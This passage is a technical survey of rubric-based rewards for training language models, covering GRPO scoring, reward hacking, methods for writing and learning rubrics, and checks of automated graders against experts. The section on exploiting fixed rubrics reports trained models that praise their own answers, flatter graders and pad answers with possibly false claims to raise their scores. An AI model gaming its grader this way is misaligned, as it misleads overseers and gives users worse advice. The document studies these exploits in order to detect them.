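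If only doctors take part in the first stage of training, the model learns features that explain doctors' choices, which limits what patients' weights can express later. If none of the doctors cared whether an answer used plain language, the model may have no feature for it, and a patient's comparisons in the second stage can't create one. The first-stage panel should therefore include patients as well as doctors.

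A new patient who hasn't compared any answers still needs some weights. The average of earlier patients' weights is a more sensible default than the average of doctors' weights, but it is also a compromise between people who may want different things.

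## Using rubrics as rewards

A reward model, whether pooled or personal, learns what experts value from the choices they make. A rubric puts those values in words, so a developer can skip the reward model and train the language model on rubric scores. Any gap or disagreement in the rubric then directly affects training.

### One training step

Most of the published experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt. One step works like this:

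1. The language model writes several answers to a prompt, often 8 or 16.
2. An automated grader marks each criterion as met or not met for each answer.
3. The marks and weights give each answer a score.
4. Training makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely, and the others less likely.

The size of the push depends on the answer's advantage:

advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

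Suppose the model writes four answers to the tenant with the broken boiler. Three are the earlier answers P, Q and R. The fourth, S, warns about eviction and recommends a dated letter, but doesn't mention the local authority. The two lawyers agree on which criteria each answer meets, and differ only in how much weight they give each criterion.

| Answer | Score, first lawyer | Advantage, first lawyer | Score, second lawyer | Advantage, second lawyer |
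|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.53 | −0.56 | 0.35 | −1.37 |
| Q | 0.47 | −0.93 | 0.65 | +0.34 |
| R | 0.58 | −0.19 | 0.53 | −0.34 |
| S | 0.84 | +1.67 | 0.82 | +1.37 |

Under the first lawyer's weights, the average is 0.605 and the standard deviation is 0.142, so S gets (0.842 − 0.605)/0.142, or 1.67. Both rubrics make S more likely, but the first lawyer's rubric makes Q less likely and the second's makes it more likely.

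The calculation doesn't measure whether any answer is good enough. Without S, the first lawyer's average would fall to 0.53 and R would have an advantage of +1.22. Training would then reinforce R's advice to stop paying rent at once, because the other two answers scored slightly lower. If all the answers have the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Because the formula divides by the standard deviation, a group whose scores differ by hundredths produces advantages as large as one whose scores differ by tenths, so a single doubtful mark can matter a great deal when the answers are similar.

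Grading costs little compared with writing the rubrics. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small training run on prompts with about seven expert-curated criteria each. Grading cost about $12 for 50 steps. The average score on held-out prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, but this probably overstates the gain, because the researchers used those same prompts to pick the best of ten versions of the model.

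### Rubrics as Rewards

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of training in medicine and science. For each of about 40,000 prompts, they had a language model write a rubric based on a reference answer. One medical prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The rubric gives the most credit for using the right formula and for recommending about 150 milliequivalents, the amount in the reference answer. It doesn't record whether another competent doctor would have given a different amount.

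The team trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with 16 answers per prompt and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the grader. They tried two ways of scoring. The first used fixed weights of 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall, 0.7 for an important criterion and 0.3 for an optional one. For the second, an overall judgement, the grader read the whole rubric, including labels such as "essential", and gave the answer a single rating from 1 to 10.

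Overall judgement did best. Compared with training on a 1-to-10 rating without a rubric, it produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of advanced science. Gunjal and colleagues found fixed weights harder to tune but easier to interpret. That is a considerable advantage when experts disagree, because lawyers can argue about whether an eviction warning should count 10 or 6. With overall judgement, GPT-4o-mini weighs the criteria itself and may weigh them differently for each answer.

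The team also tried a generic rubric that applied the same criteria to every prompt, such as being concise and containing correct information. It did worse than prompt-specific rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues attribute this to generic criteria missing both what a particular prompt requires and the usual mistakes in answers to it. For example, requiring correct information doesn't help a grader that can't identify the right dose. The generic rubric's equal weighting of criteria is unlikely to be the main reason, because in a separate test, removing the importance labels from prompt-specific rubrics slightly raised the HealthBench score, from 37.2% to 38.8%.

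Another experiment, which used HealthBench prompts for training as well as testing, shows how much of the benefit came from the reference answers.

| What the grader had during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the model's answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A machine-written rubric | 32.0% |
| A physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| A machine-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

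Either a reference answer or a machine-written rubric added about 8 points, and a rubric based on a reference answer added 12. So a project that can't afford expert rubrics could get much of the benefit by having experts write good answers instead.

For the main medical results, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the trained models, so a model that had learned to mislead it would also have scored well on the test. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but more reliable, because each question has a correct option.

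### How models exploit a fixed rubric

A model can raise its rubric score without giving better answers. Rezaei and colleagues cite earlier work in which models learned to praise their own answers, with sentences such as "The following advice is the most relevant". Graders often accepted this claim. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery and wordiness as other common exploits.

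In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separate exploits that depend on a grader's mistakes from those that would work even with a perfect grader. They trained small Qwen models on medical and science prompts with machine-written rubrics. Three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, regularly regraded the answers, but their grades didn't affect training.

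**Grader mistakes.** When GPT-4o-mini was the training grader, mistakes became more common as training went on. Early in the medical run, the three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria for which an answer had newly earned credit, and by the end they rejected 65%. With a better training grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. The typical mistakes were giving credit for half of a two-part criterion, for a point the answer only implied, or for mentioning the right topic without making the right claim. Atomic criteria should reduce the first kind.

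This was not visible in the training score, which was still rising at the end of the GPT-4o-mini run. By then, the model's HealthBench score had already peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

**Incomplete rubrics.** In the medical run with the better grader, the three stronger models also compared the trained model's answers with the untrained model's. They chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but chose the untrained model's on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

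The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain and only 8.6% on things it should avoid, so adding material was the easiest way to gain points. A model trained this way might give the tenant a correct warning about eviction and then ten remarks about court fees and repair law. If three of those remarks were wrong, the rubric would probably not penalise them.

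This evidence has limits. The judges were all language models, and the team trained each version only once. The team showed that higher scores came with longer answers and more false claims, but did not prove that the imbalance in the rubrics caused either. Physicians' rubrics in HealthBench are less lopsided, with about 22% of the weight on things to avoid. Still, the result is a strong reason not to treat a rising rubric score, including one on HealthBench, as proof of better advice.

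Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to decide when to stop training without paying for stronger graders. The model answers some prompts with the rubric in its instructions, and the developer calculates how likely the model would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This probability rises as the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria. In the runs with GPT-4o-mini, it peaked within 100 steps of when the stronger graders' scores peaked.

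*Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a second, stronger grader from another model family every 20 steps and tracks how many criteria only the training grader marks as met. To make the rubric harder to exploit, it leaves out a random subset of the criteria at each step. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubrics before training.

Another grader that uses the same rubric can't reveal what the rubric leaves out. To find those gaps, a project needs experts to compare answers from before and after training without being shown the rubric. If the experts prefer the old answers, their reasons will suggest which criteria are missing.

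### Adding criteria during training

Rezaei and colleagues use a method called Online Rubrics Elicitation to look for missing criteria during training. Suppose a prompt asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives 9 points for saying that limewater turns milky. Two answers include this fact, but one usefully adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, while the other adds an irrelevant fact about solubility in acid. Both get full marks. Someone comparing the answers would easily see the difference, but the rubric's author would have had trouble predicting it.

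At each step, the method takes eight pairs of answers to a prompt, each with one answer from the current model and one from an earlier version. A second language model, OpenAI's o3-mini in the experiments, lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. After removing duplicates, it typically adds about eight criteria to the original rubric. Some directly discourage padding, such as a criterion that the answer avoids listing too many things.

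The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on human-written rubrics, with and without the extra criteria. The prompts came from two collections, one of everyday questions and one of expert-written problems in science and mathematics. The table shows the version of the method that compares the current model with the one from the previous step.

| Measure | Untrained | Human-written rubrics | With added criteria |
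|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric score, everyday questions | 55.4 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| Rubric score, expert problems | 33.6 | 39.2 | 41.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond accuracy | 34.7% | 36.2% | 38.1% |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 30.0% | 46.4% | 55.0% |
| AlpacaEval win rate, corrected for length | 28.2% | 28.0% | 30.4% |

The rubric scores use only the original human-written criteria, so the added criteria helped the model meet the original ones. On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers with those of a reference model, the added criteria raised the win rate by 8.6 points, or 2.4 points after a correction for length. Training on the human-written rubrics alone brought no improvement after this correction. It seems to have mostly made the model write longer answers, which fits what Mahmoud and colleagues found with machine-written rubrics.

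Rezaei and colleagues also prove a limit on the harm that missing criteria can do. They assume that an answer's true quality is a weighted sum of criteria, of which the rubric lists only some. Each training step then moves the model in a slightly different direction than it would with the full list. The size of this error is at most the total weight of the missing criteria times a constant that depends on the model. If the tenant's rubric leaves out a criterion worth 2 points and another worth 3, adding the 3-point criterion lowers the limit by 60%.

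This is a worst case. A missing criterion does no harm if every answer in the group meets it, because it wouldn't have changed their relative scores. The proof also assumes that the listed criteria are right, so it doesn't cover false criteria that o3-mini adds. And it assumes one true set of weights, but the two lawyers weight the criteria differently. If o3-mini adds a seemingly helpful criterion, such as explaining how to set withheld rent aside, it could settle a dispute between cautious and combative lawyers without either group knowing. A project that uses this method should save the added criteria and have experts from both groups review a sample.

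### Who should write the rubrics

If a language model can add useful criteria, it may be able to write the whole rubric. Experiments on this seem to contradict each other.

Rezaei and colleagues trained one model on human-written rubrics and another on rubrics written by o3-mini. The model trained on human-written rubrics did better on seven of nine measures, including all four that used held-out prompts from the project's own collections. On the five public measures, its only large lead was 6.9 points in AlpacaEval's win rate, which disappeared after correcting for length. The other differences on public measures were all below one point, and the other model did better on some of them.

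Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Compute as Teacher*, had small models write rubrics for their own training. A model writes eight answers to a medical question, and a frozen copy of the original model combines them into a single reference answer. The copy then turns this answer into at least five yes-or-no criteria, and GPT-4o marks the eight answers against them. An answer that meets four of five criteria scores 0.8. For two of the three models tested, this training worked about as well on HealthBench as training on physicians' rubrics. The result is impressive because the test used physicians' rubrics, which should have favoured the models trained on them.

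Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, found that self-written rubrics could make a model less accurate. They used AI ratings to train two models to predict which of two answers was better, then gave each model rubrics it had written before this training. Accuracy fell from 55.0% to 52.8% for Tulu3 and rose from 74.7% to 75.6% for Qwen3.

| Experiment | Rubric writer | Compared with | What it measured |
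|---|---|---|---|
| Rezaei and colleagues | o3-mini | Human-written rubrics | Answers after training |
| Gunjal and colleagues | A language model, with or without a reference answer | Physicians' rubrics | Answers after training |
| Jayalath and colleagues | The model in training | Physicians' rubrics | Answers after training |
| Kawabata and Sugawara | The model that judges | No rubric | Choices between two answers |

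The last two results are compatible. Jayalath and colleagues did not test whether their rubrics helped a grader choose correctly between two similar answers, and Kawabata and Sugawara did not compare their rubrics with an expert's. A poor rubric can reverse a single close choice, but over thousands of training prompts some of the errors may cancel out. In *Compute as Teacher*, a much stronger model also applied the rubrics, and the rubric writer had eight attempts at the question to work from.

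Rubric quality matters more than the averages suggest. On a hard test, Kawabata and Sugawara's Qwen3 judge was right 61.0% of the time without a rubric, 74.7% with the better rubrics it wrote itself and 49.3% with the worse ones. A large gap was almost inevitable, though, because they had GPT-5 sort the rubrics partly by how well they separated the preferred answer from the rejected one. They also trained judges to recognise and ignore misleading rubrics, which raised average accuracy across four tests to 58.3% for Tulu3 and 78.5% for Qwen3.

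A rubric's quality seems to depend more on what its writer knows than on whether the writer is a person. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, giving the language model a reference answer added 3.9 points, and its rubrics then did as well as physicians'. Tulu3's accuracy rose to 70.4% with rubrics from a larger model. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that models asked to write medical rubrics from scratch missed the detailed clinical criteria that physicians include. The models' rubrics came closest to the physicians' when the models were shown human-written rubrics for similar questions.

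A more basic limit is that a model writing a rubric from its own answers may not catch errors they all share. If all eight answers to the tenant give the wrong notice period, the combined answer will probably repeat it, and the rubric may then reward it.

Most of the models that wrote rubrics in these experiments are now old or small, and current models would probably do better. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Handshake's AI business that writes several rubrics, keeps the one that best separates a set of sample answers, then adds and removes criteria. Its scores matched those from expert rubrics 9% better than scores from the best competing automatic method. A model trained on its rubrics did 4.5% better on HealthBench than one trained on rubrics from another automatic method. These comparisons show progress among automatic methods, but they don't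 show that experts are unnecessary.

It makes sense for experts to write reference answers, a language model to draft the criteria, and experts to correct the draft. On a disputed question, one reference answer isn't enough, because a rubric based on a cautious lawyer's answer will treat caution as correct. The project can ask a cautious lawyer and a combative one for an answer each, and have the model draft a rubric from each answer. The lawyers then need to discuss the criteria on which the two rubrics conflict.

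### Learning rubrics from comparisons

Many projects have plenty of pairwise comparisons but few rubrics. Some newer methods use the comparisons to learn what the rubrics should contain.

In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave a language model prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and asked it for criteria that explain the preference. The model then judged each pair using those criteria, and the researchers discarded the examples where it picked the rejected answer. They trained two models on the remaining examples, one to write rubrics from a prompt alone and another to compare answers using the rubrics.

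Rubric-ARM, from Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trains the two models in turn:

1. Keep the rubric writer fixed, and reward the judge when it picks the answer that the annotator preferred.
2. Keep the judge fixed, and reward the writer when its rubric leads the judge to that answer.
3. Repeat both steps with new comparisons.

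Average accuracy across the tests was 74.8%, up from 70.1% for the OpenRubrics model. Training the rubric writer before the judge lowered the average to 72.4%, probably because an unskilled judge makes a good rubric look bad.

Rubric-ARM's judge always compares two answers. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to score one answer at a time, which suits GRPO better. During training, the judge receives a reward when it scores the preferred answer above the average of several scores for the rejected one, or scores the rejected answer below the average for the preferred one.

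Scoring answers separately with yes-or-no marks produces many ties, so Rubric-ARROW uses the judge's confidence. It scores each criterion as the probability the judge gives to "met" minus the probability it gives to "not met", so probabilities of 95% and 5% give 0.90. On one test, this put 98 of 140 tied pairs in the right order, compared with 63 when ties were broken at random. On another, it ordered 68 of 115 correctly, compared with 67 at random, so confidence isn't always informative.

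Jiang and colleagues also used their model's scores to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 36.2% to 49.3%, compared with 45.6% when they used an ordinary reward model. Rubric-ARM reached 44.8% in a similar experiment, so learning a rubric doesn't guarantee a better reward signal than learning a score.

Both methods learned from the general-domain part of OpenRubrics, where few of the preferences come from professionals. One large source, UltraFeedback, consists of ratings by AI. Another labels an answer as preferred when it passes a set of automatic checks. Even the medical part, which neither method used, contains answers that small open models wrote and two reward models ranked. A learned criterion such as "supports its conclusions with evidence" is a guess at why an earlier model or annotator preferred one answer, though it may sound like a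 professional standard.

A law project could use the same methods on its own lawyers' comparisons. The rubrics would then reflect the lawyers' preferences, including any taste for long memos, which might appear as a criterion about thoroughness. The lawyers could read that criterion and object to it, which is an advantage over an ordinary reward model.

Minority views would fare worse. Suppose 60% of the lawyers prefer the cautious answer and 40% the combative one, and one lawyer judges each pair. The rubric writer would then be rewarded 60% of the time for favouring caution and 40% of the time for favouring combativeness, so training would push it towards cautious rubrics for every such prompt. A Bradley–Terry model would at least have recorded the split as a score gap of 0.41. If the project recorded who made each comparison, it could train a separate rubric writer for each group and show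 both groups the results.

Experts' own writing is another source of comparisons. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes rubrics for research papers, which the researchers revised until expert-written passages scored higher than a model's. The first rubrics gave the model's passages higher scores because they listed every claim and result a section might mention, which penalised experts for leaving things out on purpose. By the fourth round, this had reversed, and the criteria were fewer and less tied to each paper's content. The method assumes that the expert's version is better, which may not always be true, and a rubric could also succeed by recognising human style instead of quality. A legal project could check for this by having lawyers compare two human-written memos and testing whether the learned rubric's scores match their choices.

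## Checking automated graders against experts

A language model learns to give whatever answers its grader rewards, including those the grader rewards by mistake. Before training, developers need to measure how closely the grader's judgements match experts'. They can test a reward model the same way, by checking how often it gives the higher score to the answer experts prefer.

### Setting up the test

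A project should test its grader on prompts it didn't use to build the grader. If it rewrites the grader's instructions until the grader marks 200 answers correctly, accuracy on those 200 is weak evidence of how well the grader will mark new ones. Holding back only some answers to each prompt isn't enough, because a reward model may have learned which points matter for that particular question. Some of the test answers should come from late in a training run, since Mahmoud and colleagues found that a weak grader's mistakes became more common as training went on.

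At least three experts should judge each answer separately, without seeing the grader's mark. With only one expert, nobody can tell whether a mismatch is the grader's error or the expert's unusual opinion. Checking 100 answers gives only a rough estimate of how often the grader agrees with an expert. If they agree on 80, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 87%.

The project should then correct agreement for chance, for example with kappa. The HealthBench physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so a grader that marked every criterion as met would have agreed with 77% of their marks. The physicians agreed with each other almost exactly as often, but the grader's kappa would be zero.

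A grader's agreement with experts should be compared with the experts' agreement with each other. In PRBench, two experts had a kappa of 0.589, so a grader with a kappa of 0.6 with each of them would match an expert about as well as another expert does. The same 0.6 would be poor for sorting posts by suicide risk, where three psychiatrists had kappas above 0.9. But when experts barely agree, as with the psychiatrists who rated chatbots' "boundaries", a grader could reach their level of agreement almost by guessing. In that case, the project needs to clarify the criterion before using a grader.

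A single agreement figure also doesn't show which kinds of mistakes a grader makes. A grader that fails harmless answers can have the same kappa as one that passes dangerous answers. A separate count of how often the grader passes answers that the experts rejected for serious errors is therefore useful.

### Why an average of experts flatters the grader

Many projects measure how closely an automated grader agrees with the average of the experts' ratings, then compare that with how closely two individual experts agree with each other. This makes the grader look better than it is, because averaging removes much of the individual variation from the ratings.

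Suppose several lawyers rate letters to a landlord. Half of the variance in each lawyer's ratings comes from quality that all the lawyers recognise, and the other half is personal. The correlation between two lawyers' ratings (how closely they rise and fall together, where 1 is perfect) is then 0.50. If three of the lawyers average their ratings, their personal variations partly cancel out, so the ratings of a fourth lawyer who is no better than the others have a correlation of 0.61 with the average.

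A grader with 50% more individual variance than a lawyer has a correlation of 0.45 with a single lawyer, which is lower than the 0.50 between two lawyers. Its correlation with the average of three lawyers is 0.55. Someone who compares this 0.55 with the lawyers' 0.50 will wrongly conclude that the grader beats a human expert.

When the experts are about equally variable and equally good, the effect of averaging k of them is

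correlation with the average = correlation with one expert × √(k / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation between experts))

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) shows the same effect in real data. Five language models graded 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages, and three people rated each answer. For ratings of whether an answer did what the question asked, the average correlation was 0.474 between two people and 0.418 between a grader and one person. Comparing the same grader scores with the average of all three people raised the graders' figure to 0.519, as the formula predicts, which put it above the figure for two people.

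In *FinTrace*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested language models on financial tasks that require looking up data with software tools. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the models' work. To check its grading, six people working in three pairs scored samples of the work from 1 to 5. Two people scored each item, with 30 items for each quality being graded.

| Quality | Two people with each other (alpha) | Grader with the two people's average (weighted kappa) |
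|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the tools used | 0.709 | 0.631 |
| Logical order of the steps | 0.979 | 0.857 |
| Quality of the final answer | 0.567 | 0.720 |

The grader's scores for final answers seem to agree with people's scores better than people's scores agree with each other. Cao and colleagues explain that this is because they compared the grader with the average of each pair's scores. In two of the three pairs, one person scored final answers 0.8 points higher on average than the other. The midpoint is 0.4 points from each, so a grader can easily be closer to it than the two people are to each other.

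Averaging may not explain the whole gap. The two columns use different statistics, and alpha is usually the lower one when one rater is stricter. With only 30 items, some of the gap could also be due to chance. On the other two qualities, the grader did worse than the people even though it had the advantage of an averaged target.

A fair comparison measures the grader and the expert against the same target. Mukherjee and colleagues set aside each of three people in turn and compared both that person and the graders with the average of the other two. When judging whether the answer did the task, a person's correlation with that average was about 0.55, and a typical grader's was 0.49. The best of the five graders reached about 0.57, so it matched a person on this question. A project with only two experts can instead compare the grader with each of them separately.

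A grader can also be good enough for one purpose but not another. When Cao and colleagues replaced Claude with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the grader, the ranking of the 13 models tested hardly changed, but the top model's score for factual correctness fell from 2.65 to 1.93 out of 5. Either grader could therefore compare models, but a pass mark set with one would not work with the other. A stable ranking of models also does not show that a grader can choose between two answers from the same model, as training requires.

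### One expert or the majority

When experts give verdicts instead of ratings, a grader's agreement rate also depends on whether it has to match the majority or at least one expert. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used language models to grade medical or health-related output. In the 13 studies whose agreement rates it compared, graders agreed with experts 66% to 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. One grader agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time.

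A grader can match at least one expert more easily when the experts disagree more. Suppose three lawyers pass or fail each answer in a set, and they split on 40% of the answers. Either verdict on a split answer matches at least one lawyer, so a grader that tosses a coin will match on all of the split answers and, on average, half of the rest, for a total of 70%. The same grader would score 50% against the majority verdict.

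When competent lawyers differ in outlook, there is a reasonable case for counting a grader as correct if it matches any one of the experts, since it shouldn't be penalised for agreeing with the minority. But a project that uses this rule should apply it to the experts too, by measuring how often each one agrees with at least one of the others. It should also report results separately for the answers on which the experts were unanimous, because the grader can only be marked wrong on those.

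The median of 83% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the experts agreed with each other on the same material. Graders did better at checking individual facts in hospital records (89%) than at judging mental-health counselling (73%), but people probably find counselling harder to agree on too. In the ten studies for which Li and colleagues compared kappas, the median was 0.78. One of those graders agreed with experts 80% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.59, because most of the answers belonged to one category. Both medians come from small shares of the 134 studies, and researchers may be more likely to publish such figures when the grader does well.

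In the review, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators when it checked ordinary medical concepts, but only 0.24 when the researchers had altered the concepts. This drop is a good reason to include deliberately altered items in the test. A grader's inputs may change similarly during training, as the language model learns to write answers unlike those in the original test.

### When graders agree with each other

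Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether a project without enough experts can safely use several automated graders and trust them where they agree. Each figure in the table is the average correlation between two individuals, so none is raised by averaging several people's ratings.

| What they judged | Two graders | A grader and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer did the task | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 |
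| Whether the language was acceptable | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 |
| Whether the answer contained hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 |

The graders agreed with each other on language and hallucinations about as well as people did, but they agreed with people much less. They seem to share a standard that differs from the human one. Language models are trained on similar text in similar ways, so they may all reward the same polished style or miss the same unnatural phrase.

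The researchers call both qualities subjective, which is doubtful for hallucinations. Whether an answer contains a false claim is usually a matter of fact, even if raters find it hard to check. The human raters agreed only weakly with each other on this question, so some of the mismatches could be their mistakes. Someone would have to check the disputed claims to find out.

The pattern was stronger on a set of health questions in three Indian languages. When 14 automated graders compared pairs of answers, their average kappa was 0.445 with each other and 0.128 with people. The low agreement between graders and people may partly reflect inconsistent human labels. The human judgements were pooled without a record of who made each one, so nobody can calculate how well the people agreed with each other.

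Averaging several graders removes their individual variation but leaves the standard they share, so it helps only up to a point. For language, the average of all five graders correlated at about 0.38 with the average of two people, compared with 0.43 for a third person. For hallucinations, the figures were about 0.41 and 0.44. Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of such graders would stay just below the human figures, and they conclude that adding graders can't replace people. The gap is small enough that a project might accept it for low-stakes work, but the project would still need some human ratings to measure it.

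### Using graders' disagreement in training

Disagreement between graders may be a useful sign that at least one is wrong, even if agreement is weak evidence that they are right. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) used disagreement to filter the reward signal when training a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on the medical and science rubrics that Gunjal and colleagues had built.

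The choice of grader made a large difference even with the same rubrics. With five graders, the trained model's HealthBench score ranged from 29.6% to 33.9%, compared with 25.7% before training.

The team then combined the ratings of two graders, giving more weight to a grader when it was more confident. They measured confidence from the probabilities each grader assigned to the ratings from 1 to 5. When the two ratings for an answer were more than 1.2 points apart, they replaced its score with the average score of the other answers in its group, so that training neither encouraged nor discouraged it.

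| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 33.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 33.9% |
| Both, weighted by confidence | 33.0% |
| Both, weighted by confidence, with disputed answers set aside | 36.4% |

Averaging two graders did not beat using the better one alone. Liu and colleagues credit most of the gain to setting disputed answers aside. With another pair of graders, doing so raised the score from 30.7% to 34.7%, although it removed only about 5% of the answers.

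The evidence for this is mixed. When the team set disputed answers aside but gave DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini equal weight, the score was 29.5%, well below that of either grader alone. In a test on 1,000 prompts, either raising or lowering the cut-off slightly gave worse results than using no filter. The team chose the cut-off using prompts from HealthBench itself, and their margins of error for HealthBench don't cover variation between training runs. On the science test, where they trained each version five times, the gain over the best single grader was too small to distinguish from chance.

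Liu and colleagues also warn that the filter could remove an answer because one grader correctly detected a danger that the other missed. Suppose one grader marks an answer down for telling the tenant to stop paying rent at once, and the other gives it full marks. Removing the answer keeps training from rewarding the advice, but also from discouraging it. A project with lawyers available would do better to send them a sample of the disputed answers. If the lawyers disagree too, the graders' disagreement may reflect a real difference of outlook.

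### Benchmarks that keep only agreed answers

A project can use a published benchmark to choose a reward model instead of running its own test. *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is one such benchmark, built from 1,331 pairs of legal answers, mostly about Chinese law. The questions range from reciting a statute to drafting an indictment, and each has a reference answer.

They built the pairs in four steps:

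1. Annotators with legal training wrote a rubric for each question, based on the reference answer.
2. About 30 language models answered the questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored most of the answers against the rubrics, and simple rules scored the rest.
3. The team paired a high-scoring answer with one that scored at least 10% lower.
4. One of five master's students in law chose the better answer. The team kept the pair only if the student's choice matched the automatic scores.

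Claude Opus 4.7 did best, choosing the preferred answer 86.9% of the time, or 91.8% when it could see the reference answer. The best specialised reward model reached 78.3%. Qwen3-8B scored 75.7% when the researchers asked it to compare the answers. Turning it into an ordinary reward model and training it on 39,000 legal pairs lowered the score to 73.0%. Training it to write out its judgement raised the score to 79.0%.

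The benchmark seems to measure something useful. The researchers had ten of the reward models each pick the best of four answers to questions from two other legal tests. The models that ranked higher on the benchmark nearly always picked better answers. But the differences were small, with average scores between 50.9 and 54.3, and the researchers used only 50 questions from each test.

The fourth step makes the labels cleaner but removes the evidence of the automatic scorer's mistakes. Suppose the scorer is right on 85% of 1,000 pairs, the student is right on 90%, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right on 765 pairs and both are wrong on 15, so the team keeps 780 pairs with about 98% correct labels. It drops 135 of the scorer's 150 mistakes because the student's answers differed. The scorer would then get 100% when checked against the remaining labels, although it was right on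 only 85% of the original pairs.

Other graders that make the same mistakes as the scorer also get higher scores, because the filter removes the pairs that would have exposed those mistakes. If graders share a standard, as in the study by Mukherjee and colleagues, this could raise many of the scores. The filter also removes pairs on which a competent lawyer might defend either answer, so a reward model can do well on this benchmark and still handle disputed legal advice badly.

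In a separate check on 5% of the pairs, two people agreed 79% of the time, and people agreed with the automatic scores 80% of the time. If the students doing the filtering agreed with the scores about as often, they removed about a fifth of the pairs. Claude was tested only on pairs where a person and the scorer had already agreed, so its 86.9% doesn't show that it judges better than a person.

People agreed with each other most often on writing tasks (96%), which is surprising because these had by far the longest questions. On these tasks, the students could read the automated grader's reasons before choosing. Those reasons may have helped them find real errors in long documents, but may also have persuaded them to accept the grader's result. A project that wants an independent check should collect the expert's choice first and show the grader's reasons afterwards.

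*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) introduces a different dataset with almost the same name, LegalRewardBench (LRB). It contains 1,220 pairs about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, and tests whether a reward model scores responses higher when they stick to the supplied documents and decline to answer if those documents are insufficient. Language models supplied all the labels. When the researchers rebuilt the pairs with labels from other models, 91.7% kept the same preferred answer. This shows that the labels are stable across graders, but not that a criminal lawyer would choose the same answers.

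### Judging research proposals

A benchmark can also select its items by how sure the experts are, without using a grader's output. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) did this for a task with no reference answers. Experienced AI safety researchers judged proposals for experiments, and the benchmark tested whether language models could predict which of two proposals the researchers preferred. The researchers discussed their disagreements and could then revise their scores. The benchmark kept only judgements that the researchers said they held with strong confidence, which left 92 pairs.

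The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preference 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would match it 77% of the time. The 77% applies to confident judgements made after a discussion, so researchers would probably agree less often on an ordinary set of proposals. The models did badly even though these pairs should have been among the clearer ones. Coin tosses would usually score between 40% and 60% on 92 pairs, so even Fable 5's result is only just distinguishable from guessing.

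When the team posted *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that the researchers who acted as judges had too few resources to form a considered opinion. If so, the labels may record first impressions, and a model could lose marks for a preference the judges would share after a day's reading. Giving some of the judges a day to read, then counting how many of their labels changed, would test the objection.
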